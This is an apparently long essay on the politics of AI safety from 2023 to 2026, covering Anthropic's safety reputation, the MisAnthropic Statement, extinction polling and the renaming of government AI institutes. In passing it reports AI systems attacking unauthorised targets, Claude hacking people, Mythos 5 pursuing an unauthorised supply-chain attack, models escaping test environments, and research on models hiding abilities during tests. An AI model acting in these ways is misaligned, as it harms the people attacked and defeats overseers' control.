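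To show what could be lost through distrust, the letter discusses OpenAI's recent disclosure of its models' *perplexity*, a measure of how well they predict text. A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options. Labs guard such figures closely because they show how fast the underlying models are improving. Zarkesh called the disclosure an olive branch, since labs could use the measure to agree on limits and OpenAI had no assurance that its competitors would publish theirs. Zarkesh admits that the measure is a very rough guide to the harm a model can do, and that OpenAI may favour it for competitive reasons. But Zarkesh expects reasonable arguments against almost any such scheme, and worries that even Anthropic may struggle to separate those arguments from its own interest in staying ahead.

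### The MisAnthropic Statement

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, *The MisAnthropic Statement* appeared online. The Center for AI Safety organised it. The center's director, Dan Hendrycks, had the idea for the 2024 study of safetywashing. The three-sentence statement accuses Anthropic of racing to build the self-improving AI that it warns about, and of using "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public" while weakening its pledges and lobbying for rules that suited it. It concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". The introduction acknowledges that Anthropic's rivals are racing too, but says that only Anthropic presents itself as an AI safety company and uses that reputation for commercial and political ends.

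Frank (2026), in *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart*, counted about 430 signatures by the next evening, and there were more than 1,000 by 24 November. The signatories include the economist Oliver Hart and the physicist Sheldon Glashow, both Nobel laureates, three winners of the Fields Medal in mathematics, and the former prime minister of Nepal. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, David Krueger, the founders of PauseAI, and Geoffrey Irving, who had led DeepMind's work on Sparrow, also signed. Other signatories include Émile Torres, who blames the safety community for starting the race, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible.

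Constantin (2026), in *'Not a safe AI company'*, remarks that the signatories rarely agree on anything about AI. This makes the statement more striking but also harder to interpret. A pause campaigner may sign because Anthropic is building dangerous machines, and an accelerationist because Anthropic wants the government to restrict those machines. The phrase "self-serving regulation" suits both, since it doesn't specify whether the regulation was too strong or too weak. The Center for AI Safety means it was too weak, and says Anthropic lobbied to weaken AI safety bills. Several signatories also run or have founded AI companies, including a co-founder of xAI, which competes directly with Anthropic.

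Amodei's essays support the first charge, that Anthropic warns of recursive self-improvement while pursuing it. The statement's claim that Anthropic weakened its pledges "quietly" is doubtful, because the February revision was public and the press covered it.

The charge about lobbying rests partly on a draft bill that Anthropic gave to a few congressional offices and that leaked in October. According to Calvin, the draft contained some good provisions but would have overridden significant parts of state law and made it very hard for the federal government to block a dangerous model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes a reply from Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team. Cimino wrote that the draft put ideas Anthropic had long advocated into legislative language, and did not include everything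 it would like to see in law. Mowshowitz answered that when a company circulates a bill, people take it as what the company is asking for. Anthropic can point to its support for SB 53 in its defense.

Anthropic's closest thing to an answer is Amodei's essay of 30 November. In it he calls for mandatory testing, embedded evaluators and legal limits on the pace of development, proposals that go well beyond the leaked draft. He also restates the company's purpose in terms that would not satisfy many of the signatories. He still considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", though he writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

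Soares (posting as So8res) makes a more careful version of the moral charge in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (2026). He isn't sure whether it is wrong to build a technology that threatens everyone's life if you could do so more safely than your competitors. But he thinks anyone who does has an even greater duty to change the circumstances that seem to require it. He complains that when a television interviewer asked Amodei in September whether AI could kill all humans, Amodei changed the subject. By this standard, a lab should use its reputation mainly to tell the public how bad the situation is, even if that endangers its business. But the same reputation gives the lab a reason not to, because the company is worth more if people think the danger is being handled well.

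### Staff, customers and capital

Amodei and Anthropic's critics agree that the company's reputation for safety attracts staff. Amodei has seen thousands of recruits, though he also has an interest in believing this. Zarkesh joined largely out of belief in the company's sincerity, and then did research on making Claude better at operating computers, which is capabilities work. Anthropic would presumably have filled the post anyway, so the net effect depends on how much better Zarkesh was than the next candidate. Across thousands of recruits, even a small average difference could matter to a company whose lead is a few months.

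It is much less clear that customers care. Delaney and colleagues thought a good reputation for safety would probably bring in customers, and cited surveys in which most people were worried about AI and supported safety efforts. But people who express concern in a survey may still buy the best product, and Anthropic's third quarter of 2026 suggests that they do. Its revenue rose 45 per cent from the previous quarter, to $16.8 billion, which Mowshowitz considered disappointing for a company that had been growing even faster. Anthropic's reputation for safety did not prevent this slowdown, which he attributed mainly to models that users disliked and a strong new model from OpenAI.

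Anthropic decided to stop offering businesses *zero data retention*, under which it keeps no copy of what they send to Claude, and then reversed the decision. Zarkesh counts the reversal as a case of a safety policy giving way to competition. Keeping records is a safety measure, since it makes misuse easier to detect, but many businesses wanted less of it because they would rather not have an AI company store their documents.

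Safety-minded donors led Anthropic's first funding rounds, when it had little to sell, and the founders' reputation was probably decisive for some of them. By June 2026 the company was worth $965 billion, and investors could look at its revenue. There is no sign that the MisAnthropic Statement put them off. Its thousand signatures denying Anthropic's safety reputation should have worried any investors who were paying for that reputation, but few fund managers would change their plans because of a website that appeared the day before.

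If the same people had built the same models without ever calling Anthropic a safety company, they would have had more trouble recruiting in the early years and might have turned to less patient investors. By 2026 they would probably be selling nearly as much. The largest difference might be in how others treated them. Few people would have thought the company was on their side, and fewer would have felt betrayed.

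### Whether the reputation restrains the company

Employees who joined Anthropic because they believed in its mission can threaten to leave if the company departs from it. One employee, responding to a long critical essay, said they kept a written list of lines and were ready to resign if the company crossed any of them. Such threats matter most where talent is scarce. But Zarkesh writes that few people leave, and the February revision did not cause a mass departure. Employees who believe the world is safer with Anthropic ahead also have a reason to relax their lines rather than resign.

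Outside criticism seems to have had some effect. Calvin's list prompted a long reply from Amodei and an admission of mistakes. Anthropic also walked back a letter to Congress that had blamed incidents of Claude hacking people mainly on a misconfiguration. At the end of October, Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic would not slow down unless the whole industry did. A month later, Anthropic announced that it was unilaterally delaying a training run. The delay may owe more to Amodei's alarm about an incident at OpenAI than to criticism. In that incident, a swarm of AI agents attacked targets that nobody had told them to attack, and Amodei's September essay gives it as one of two reasons for wanting to slow down. Still, ignoring such an incident would hurt a chief executive who has called himself cautious for six years more than one who never had.

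The signatories of the MisAnthropic Statement singled out Anthropic, which admits outside evaluators, because it claims to be safe. They issued no such statement about companies that claim less. Executives at other companies might conclude that it is better to promise nothing, which would be another harmful association effect, this one caused by Anthropic's critics. But holding Anthropic to lower standards because it has at least made promises would let it keep its reputation for safety without earning it.

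### A field concentrated in one company

The researcher who thought voluntary promises were unlikely to hold also estimated that Anthropic's share of the AI safety field's talent grew from less than half in 2024, when it was already the largest of any organisation, to a clear majority by 2026. The researcher wrote that the safety community no longer really existed independently of the company.

The claim is about talent weighted by skill, and nobody has published a count. People who agree about where every researcher works could still disagree about whether Anthropic has a majority of the talent, because the answer depends on how much weight they give to skill. Suppose the field has 100 outstanding researchers and 900 others, and Anthropic employs 60 of the first group and 100 of the second. It then has 16 per cent of the people. It has 37 per cent of the talent if an outstanding researcher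 is worth ten of the others, and 53 per cent if one is worth fifty.

Other participants in the discussion called the conclusion exaggerated because there are many safety organisations besides Anthropic. One thought it false for governance, forecasting and work on public opinion, but plausible for technical research. Outsiders lack access to the strongest models. They also can't be sure that a result is new, because the labs publish some results late or not at all.

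Concentrating safety researchers at one company is not necessarily bad. If Amodei is right, the best place for them is inside a careful company at the frontier. But the whole field then depends on that company's judgement. If Anthropic is wrong about how hard alignment is, or if money and status bias its thinking, there will be fewer able people elsewhere to notice. Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, who are important donors to AI safety, also invested in Anthropic, so a small research group may hesitate to criticise the company even if no donor has asked it not to.

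Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT who chairs the Future of Life Institute, argued in 2025 that the AI safety community had split into two camps. Camp A wants to "race to superintelligence safely". Its members think capitalism or China makes superintelligence inevitable, so their own company or country should be the one to build it. Camp B thinks nobody should race, because superintelligence would be impossible to control or would give its owners too much power. Tegmark noted that people from both camps, including Amodei, Hassabis and Altman, had signed a 2023 statement on the risk of extinction. In 2025 he offered the heads of all the American frontier labs a new statement against building superintelligence under present conditions, and none signed. An employee of one leading company told him that he would have signed if he had not feared for his career.

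According to Tegmark, most people outside the field, including senior decision-makers, don't know about this split and assume that everyone worried about AI is on the same side. A politician who hears that safety researchers work at Anthropic may conclude that the field endorses what Anthropic is doing, even though many people in the field want the company to stop.

The division was already too simple by 2026. Tegmark associated Camp A with voluntary commitments and Camp B with binding law, but Amodei now asks for binding law as well. Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project hold a position with elements of both camps. They want to pause AI research as soon as possible and negotiate with China, but if China insisted on racing, they would resume research as slowly as they could without losing.

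The size of each camp is also unclear. One reader of Tegmark's post concluded that most of effective altruism was in Camp A, and therefore stopped identifying with the movement. Another replied with a poll of 39 people on the Effective Altruism Forum, in which 13 per cent wanted nobody ever to build AGI, 26 per cent wanted some kind of pause immediately, and 21 per cent wanted one if a particular event or threshold made it necessary. Only 5 per cent wanted to speed up AI in a safe American lab. The first reader answered that the opinions of ordinary members were irrelevant, because the people with money and influence had invested in Anthropic.

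## Extinction warnings and what the public worries about

People from both of Tegmark's camps signed the one-sentence 2023 statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Altman, Hassabis and Amodei first among the notable signatories, but Meta's leaders did not sign. Other signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had shared the Turing Award (computing's highest prize), experts on climate change and nuclear technology, and a former president of Estonia.

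In *Statement on AI Extinction*, an announcement for the effective altruist community, the organisers hoped to bring the danger further into the "overton window", the range of opinions people can voice in politics without seeming extreme. The statement also tied the field's name to its most alarming message, because the Center for AI Safety published it. In 2016 Amodei and his co-authors had written that nobody needed extreme scenarios to discuss AI accidents, but in 2023 he signed the statement, a single sentence about the risk of extinction. Hendrycks, the center's director, mentioned misinformation and other present dangers in the press release, but far more people saw the statement itself.

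### The charge of distraction

AI ethics scholars had already objected to an open letter of March 2023 that asked labs to pause the training of more powerful systems for six months. In *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) complained that the letter addressed none of the harms AI was already causing, including the exploitation of workers, the mass taking of data, a flood of synthetic text and images, and the concentration of power in a few hands. They wanted laws that would make companies disclose their training data and answer for what their products produce. Before ChatGPT's success, Gebru had also complained, in *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’* (2022), that effective altruism was driving the AI research agenda.

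In *AI safety on whose terms?*, the philosopher Lazar and the sociologist Nelson noted that the big AI firms were reportedly investing heavily in AI safety while cutting their "trust and safety" teams, which deal with harm from existing products. They argued that a purely technical field couldn't limit the dangers of advanced AI, because these also depend on the people and institutions around the technology.

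Deepak P (2024), in *AI Safety*, is more concerned with the word "safety". A hiring program might reject an applicant for reasons that track her race or gender, and give no explanation. The program could still work as its makers expected and be secure against hackers, and the applicant couldn't prove that anything went wrong. If "safe" means free of visible failures, the company could call this program safe. Deepak P fears that exploitative systems will get a "veneer of safety" this way.

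Deepak P also thinks the new enthusiasm for AI safety has influenced European law. The 2021 draft of the EU's AI Act mostly used "safety" for the health and safety of people, while a European Parliament press release in December 2023 referred to making AI itself safe. This evidence is weak because it compares a draft law with a press release, and the same sentence of the release included a promise to protect fundamental rights.

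### What happens when people read about extinction

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested the charge of distraction on ordinary readers between February and June 2024. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered the experiments, recording their hypotheses before they collected the data. There were 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in the first experiment, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third.

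One group read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, each with a short opening text. A second group read about present harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the texts would differ in topic but not in tone. Across the three studies, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely the harms were within ten years, and how much they would matter if they happened.

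The extinction headlines did change minds about extinction. They raised ratings of AI's capability to cause it by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. Their effects on ratings of present harms were smaller and less consistent:

| Rating of present harms | Scale | Earlier study | Third study |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| How capable AI is of causing them | 1 to 5 | +0.18 (first study) | +0.12 |
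| How likely they are | 1 to 10 | +0.36 (second study) | +0.07 |
| How much they would matter | 1 to 10 | −0.42 (second study) | +0.11 |

Only the −0.42 supports the distraction charge. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses, and even if none of the predicted effects existed, about three would pass the usual 5 per cent test by chance. After they corrected for this, the drop narrowly missed significance (P = 0.051), and it did not recur in the third and largest study. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that the third study rules out a drop of more than about 0.2 points. The two estimates still average about −0.15, so a small distracting effect is possible.

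Participants in the third study also thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than extinction, and more likely to cause them, whichever headlines they had read. The LessWrong post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* concluded that the distraction claim "simply is not true", which is too strong. A September 2026 review, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, still treats the question as contested, because the experiments don't show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Apparently no independent team has repeated the experiments either.

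Part of the difficulty is that a questionnaire asks every participant to rate the same list of harms, so nobody can overlook one such as biased hiring software. But a newspaper editor with room for one story about AI, or a parliamentary committee with one free afternoon, has to leave something out. Four researchers argued in the magazine *Noema* in 2023 that distraction works this way, because institutions have limited attention and people take cues from one another about where to direct it.

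### Laws, searches and grants

*Attention on existential risk from AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, looked for signs outside the laboratory that attention to existential risk draws attention away from existing harms. Its author, who works in AI governance and is closer to the safety side, gathered data up to late 2023. That October, Joy Buolamwini, the founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, warned that talk of hypothetical dangers shifts money and legislative attention away from existing ones. At the end of the month, President Biden issued an executive order on AI that covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as catastrophic risks, and Buolamwini called it "quite comprehensive". Members of Congress also introduced bills on deepfakes, workers' rights and privacy.

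The British government's AI Safety Summit in November fits the charge better. Three of its four roundtables on risks covered subjects related to extinction, and only one covered democracy, human rights and fairness. The organisers said that existing international processes and national governments were better placed to deal with present harms. That division of labour is reasonable if ministers give those other processes as much attention as they gave the summit.

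The author also modelled how Google searches for other topics changed with searches about extinction risk, after accounting for general interest in AI. When searches about extinction rose by one standard deviation, a measure of how much a figure normally varies, searches for the Algorithmic Justice League rose by 0.3 standard deviations, while searches for "copyright" fell by 0.3 and searches for "AI ethics" fell by 0.1. For most topics, the estimated effect was indistinguishable from zero. The model assumes that nothing else drove both kinds of search, an assumption the author admits is wrong.

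Grants to groups that work on present harms mostly grew. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years in 2021 and $1.33 million over three years in August 2023, so the yearly amount roughly quadrupled. Ford also increased its support for Gebru's research institute. The same list shows a $1 million grant to that institute from the MacArthur Foundation in 2021 but none in 2023. On 1 November 2023, ten foundations promised more than $200 million for work on present harms.

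These figures make a sudden collapse of interest in present harms very unlikely. They don't rule out a smaller loss, because money and attention for almost everything related to AI were growing after ChatGPT, and ethics groups might have grown faster without the competition. The figures are also three years old. In *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control* (2026), Karl Bode accuses the press of letting doomsday stories overshadow a deadlier problem, that American regulators no longer function. Nobody seems to have measured how much other coverage those stories displaced.

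The forum post's author came to think the argument unimportant, because people who agreed about the size of the risks would have nothing left to dispute. This seems right about attention, since moving some of it to the possibility that AI might kill everyone isn't a distraction if that possibility is real. But it doesn't answer Deepak P, because a discriminatory hiring program that is certified as safe does harm whatever one believes about extinction.

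### The charge of advertising

Journalists questioned the motives behind the extinction statement as soon as it came out. The Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of ‘risk of extinction’ from new technology* (2023) quoted the paper's columnist Brian Merchant, who had written that "apocalyptic doomsaying about the terrifying power of AI" was good marketing for an executive like Altman. Another technology writer, Alex Kantrowitz, suspected that the warnings were linked to AI executives' calls for regulation. Social media companies such as Facebook had earlier asked for regulation and then had a say when politicians wrote the laws.

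Both versions came back in September 2026, when warnings from inside the labs reached a much larger public. Jacob Coxon, the researcher who accused Anthropic of gambling with people's lives, wrote that those building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that this was "not a marketing stunt". Richard Seymour replied in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) that insiders who talk like this mean that their own work is supremely important and demands unprecedented investment. He combined the two charges, adding that the fantasy of extinction distracts from the damage AI already does.

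Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, called all such stories "clearly false". In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026), he gave three reasons: experts with no ties to the companies are just as worried, the companies' leaders were worried before they had companies, and the supposed plots would be "incredibly dumb".

A 2024 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues covered 1,580 researchers, most of them academics, who had presented papers at large AI conferences. More than half gave at least a 10 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Seventy-two per cent thought safety research should have a higher priority. The survey is the fourth in a series, according to an *FAQ* that AI Impacts published before the results. People who fear AI may be more willing to answer such surveys. *Thousands of AI Authors on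 the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, describes the steps they took to limit and measure that bias in the previous wave, which had 2,778 respondents.

A survey made up mostly of academics can't show that they are as worried as company staff, but Alexander only needs to show that many people with no AI product to sell are worried. Gebru and colleagues answered this argument in 2023, writing that academics enjoying an "AI summer" largely depend on Silicon Valley for money. The worry of people who gave up money is harder to explain by financial dependence. Daniel Kokotajlo, for example, left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to promise not to criticise it, which could have cost him $2 million in shares. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, runs a $3 billion AI company and says he isn't worried.

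### What Amodei said in 2013

Alexander's best-documented example of an early worrier is Amodei. On 27 October 2013, two years before OpenAI existed, he took part in a long conversation about the strategy of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He was then a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics at Stanford. The others were Yudkowsky, MIRI's director Luke Muehlhauser, Holden Karnofsky and Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student in computer science.

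Alexander writes that the company leaders were giving "the exact same warnings" before they had companies. The conversation summarized in MIRI (2014) doesn't support that, because Amodei spent much of it arguing that Yudkowsky was too worried. According to the summary, Yudkowsky described an AI that pursues smiling faces instead of human happiness and covers the universe with them. Amodei and Steinhardt found this kind of failure implausible. They also thought it should not be too hard to examine the internal state of an AI that only answers questions. Anthropic's interpretability researchers are still working on that problem.

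In Open Philanthropy's transcript *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014), Amodei doubted that an AI would be dangerous merely because it contained parts nobody could understand. But when Yudkowsky said an error in the part of a system that modifies itself could distort its future purpose, Amodei answered, "Right, clearly." He evidently took the subject seriously when he had nothing to gain from it.

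By July 2017, Amodei was working at OpenAI and telling the 80,000 Hours podcast that he feared an arms race in which companies would neglect safety. Altman had also written about the danger before he co-founded OpenAI. Amodei's growing alarm could be explained by his growing financial interest in AI or by AI's growing capabilities, but the second explanation also fits the academics.

### How a sincere warning can sell

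The argument about business sense is the weakest of the three, because whether frightening people is bad for business depends on which people. A company that persuades the public its product may kill them invites lawmakers to restrict it. In the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 86 per cent of Americans wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 74 per cent had little or no trust in the companies' leaders. But Anthropic mentioned extinction in its prospectus and then raised a record sum. A company that urgently needs capital may care more about investors this year than about voters in a few years' time.

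Not all of Alexander's opponents believe in a plot. Karpf (2026), in *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in*, accepts that the insiders mean what they say but thinks they are wrong. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, grants that the risks may be real but argues that the warnings help to sell the technology, "intentional or not". He jokes that an AI that could end civilisation can surely deal with your work emails. Evidence about what Amodei believed in 2013 can't refute Serazio's argument, which is about the effect of the warnings, not the motive for them.

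A sincere warning may even help sell the product. Customers discount a salesman's claim that his product is powerful, because he would say that anyway. They are more inclined to believe an engineer who admits that she is frightened of what she has built, because she seems to be speaking against her own interest. Having independent scientists like Hinton and Bengio on the same list could add to this effect by making Altman's estimate of what AI might become look less like salesmanship. But the company leaders' signatures also let critics dismiss the scientists' warning as part of an advertisement.

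Few people have measured how much money extinction warnings brought in. Musk's investment in DeepMind after his lunch with Hassabis is a clear case of danger attracting investment, but DeepMind then had hardly anything else to show. By 2026 businesses could try the products and investors could read the revenue figures, so they probably learned little from a warning that they couldn't find out in other ways. Researchers could test directly whether warnings increase demand for AI by showing managers the extinction headlines that Hoes and Gilardi used and asking what they would pay for an AI system.

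### Public concern in 2025 and 2026

General unease about AI has hardly changed since 2023, when the extinction statement appeared. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that the share of American adults who feel more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 38 per cent in 2022 to 52 per cent in 2023. It was 50 per cent in 2025 and 52 per cent in June 2026. Chatbots also spread in 2023, so the figures can't separate their effect from that of the statement.

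YouGov (2025) found that 43 per cent of Americans were concerned about AI ending the human race in June 2025, up from 37 per cent in March, though the margin of error was about four points, so the rise may be partly noise. Over the same three months, the share who were very concerned about deepfakes rose from 58 to 63 per cent, with similar increases for dependence on technology and loss of human contact. Based on Hoes and Gilardi's results, one would expect these worries to grow together.

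Concern about jobs was less steady. In YouGov's poll, the share of workers who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in their own industry fell from 48 per cent in August 2024 to 31 per cent in June 2025. But according to the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), the share of adults who expected fewer job opportunities in general rose from 56 per cent in April 2025 to 70 per cent in March 2026.

Fear of extinction has also grown among liberals but not among conservatives. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals who were worried rose from 42 per cent in 2023 to 61 per cent in 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45 to 44 per cent. In September's Quinnipiac poll, 73 per cent of all adults were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. That is far above YouGov's 43 per cent, but Quinnipiac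 asked about a potential threat, which is easier to agree with than the end of the human race, and its poll followed weeks of news about rogue AI agents. Even then, 52 per cent were more worried about people using AI to do harm than about AI agents acting on their own, while 33 per cent were more worried about the agents.

Believing that AI is likely to drive humanity extinct doesn't seem to make voters treat it as a top issue. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters from just before the summer, in which 27 per cent thought extinction from AI likely. Only 6 per cent of all voters put AI among their two most important issues. Since 25 per cent thought extinction likely but did not put AI in their top two, about 2 per cent did both. So roughly 7 per cent of those who expected extinction treated AI as a top issue,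 hardly more than the 6 per cent among all voters.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), some of whom work for groups that want more public pressure on AI companies, conclude that messages about extinction have not produced lasting mobilisation. They found that concern rises when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health. If they are right, people who fear extinction have a practical reason to spend more time on the present harms that critics accuse them of ignoring.

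## The political turn against the words "AI safety", 2025–2026

Public unease about AI changed slowly after 2023, but politicians turned against the word "safety" within about two years. At the end of 2023, governments were using it in the names of institutes and a summit. By the middle of 2025, the British and American institutes had both dropped it from their names, and in September 2026 the American government began to attack the people behind the field as well. If the word itself was doing harm, the work should have fared better after the institutes dropped it.

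### New names for institutes and summits

Britain hosted the AI Safety Summit in November 2023, France hosted the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, and India hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi a year later. In Paris, US Vice President JD Vance told delegates that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety.

Three days after Vance's speech, Britain's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said the new name reflected a focus on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would not deal with bias or freedom of speech. Kyle promised that its work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. However, eWeek's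 *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* called the change a significant departure from the original mandate.

In a letter to the chair of Parliament's science committee, Kyle (2025) added that the name matched what the public expected of such a body and that other government programmes were handling bias. He kept the safety community's main concern within the institute's remit, writing that danger might come from "the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them.

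The American change came in June 2025 and was more hostile. In the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), Lutnick complained that officials had used national security as a pretext for "censorship and regulations". He turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which would make voluntary testing agreements with companies, evaluate foreign models, and oppose "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad. Its tests would focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyber-attacks and biological weapons.

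So officials in both countries were mainly rejecting the everyday sense of "safety", which covers biased answers and rules about what a chatbot may say. Neither government cited talk of extinction as its reason, although the phrase "demonstrable risks" mostly excludes dangers that nobody has yet seen. The rejection also hurt researchers who worried about catastrophe, because they had adopted the same broad word.

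### What happened to the work

Britain's AI Security Institute had over 30 technical staff according to an early, undated description on its website, and more than 100 according to the 2025–26 annual report from DSIT, its parent department. The same report describes the institute as the world's leading government body for "AI safety and security research", so the department still used the word "safety" after removing it from the institute's name.

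The AI Security Institute's research still covered the topics that had worried the founders of the field. *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025), by the institute's director, lists a benchmark for early signs that models can copy themselves, and methods for catching models that hide their abilities during tests. It also mentions that the international network of such institutes had changed its name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. In October 2026 the institute published an examination of why Anthropic's model Mythos 5 had pursued an unauthorised supply-chain attack. A supply-chain attack reaches its victims through software or services they rely on.

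The institute was new and AI models were becoming more dangerous, so it would probably have expanded anyway. Its growth shows that the work could continue without the old name, but not that the new one helped. The word "security" also attracted criticism. AI Now (2025), the research group that had accused Anthropic of a veneer of safety, saw the institute's partnership with a Ministry of Defence laboratory as a turn towards using frontier AI in defence.

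For about a year, CAISI seemed to benefit from its new name. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, welcomed the change as a continuation of the old institute's core mission, while Carvao (2025) thought it put speed and competition ahead of public accountability. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science director, told Congress in January 2026 that CAISI could "benefit from more resources" (FedScoop, 2026). According to *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), the administration asked to raise CAISI's funding from $11 million to $28 million in the 2027 budget, while proposing to cut the agency that houses it by 28 per cent, not counting projects earmarked by Congress.

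CAISI's supporters also adopted the new vocabulary. In the *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), members of Congress asked for more money for the agency to support AI "innovation, interpretability, testing, security, and evaluation". The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a draft bill by a Republican and a Democrat (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026), has a separate section on CAISI.

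CAISI was still very small. IFP, a Washington think tank, put CAISI's funds for 2026 at about $15 million, including part of a loan the government had arranged under CAISI's old name. IFP estimated that CAISI needed $84 million a year to do everything the administration had asked of it. The United States would have to spend $850 million to match Britain's spending as a share of the government budget.

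Long after the centre dropped "safety" from its name, it began to lose its independence. In April 2026 its new head, Collin Burns, left within a week. According to Washington Post sources cited in *Новий «цар» ШІ Трампа вже пішов у відставку* (Сизов, 2026), officials pushed Burns out because he had worked at Anthropic, which was in conflict with the administration. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*).

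In June the press reported that CAISI had been ordered to stop publishing its test results. A letter from Senator Ted Budd's office (2026) asked the White House to let it continue. Budd, a Republican, said the centre was a trusted partner of American companies and had exposed weaknesses in Chinese models. By November staff were reporting informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) added that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing research.

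It also had another new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Around 2015, people had used "AI safety" as the sober alternative to talk of superintelligence, but the American government now found "safety" embarrassing and replaced it with "super intelligence".

CAISI's troubles are hard to blame on the word "safety", which it no longer used. If the Post's sources are right, Burns lost a job because of a former employer rather than anything he had found, which is a clear association effect. But the association was with Anthropic, so a different name for the centre would not have removed it.

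### The events of September 2026

That summer, Anthropic and OpenAI announced about a week apart that their models had broken out of test environments and gained access to real computer systems. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had done pretraining research at both companies, resigned from Anthropic and posted seven messages on X. *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026) reproduces them in full. Coxon wrote that many people at OpenAI had not taken in what was at stake, while people at Anthropic had, but felt they had to win the race because nobody else would act responsibly. He called this a "hubristic gamble" that a private company had no right to start. He was hopeful about agreements between American labs, but thought that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on making models more capable.

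Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to the Associated Press story in Fortune, *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Five days later they had 169 million views. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) puts this at 28 times the figure for Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI. X counts a view each time a post appears on a screen, so one person can account for several. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). Senator Bernie Sanders said he would introduce a bill to pause AI development.

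Dario Amodei then said that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, and published his first essay on pacing the frontier. Altman, Hassabis and Musk also called for a slower pace. More than a thousand lab employees had supported the idea in July but received much less public attention.

The government responded within a week of the resignation. On Monday 14 September, Trump told Jensen Huang, the head of the chip-maker Nvidia, that "the robots will not be taking over" and that the whole thing was a hoax. The Pentagon posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, a Pentagon under-secretary, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology. *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) describes how the administration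 was using memes to cast effective altruists as the enemy.

The following week, a memo by one of Trump's political advisers was circulating in the White House. Curi and Caputo (2026) obtained a copy and reported on it in *Scoop*. The adviser wrote that effective altruism had "built the AI-doom pipeline" and that it put "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families". The mention of shrimp refers to effective altruists' interest in whether such animals can suffer.

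### Who was doing the attacking

Tyler Johnston spent those weeks collecting the attacks posted on X. *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) describes how he used keyword searches and AI tools to gather over 10,000 posts and identify dozens of accounts spreading the message. He sorted the posts into nine lines of attack, which included calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", calling AI safety a project of the "woke left", attacking the testing organisation METR, and arguing that existing liability law made new regulation unnecessary. All nine had been around for some time, and all rose sharply just after Coxon resigned.

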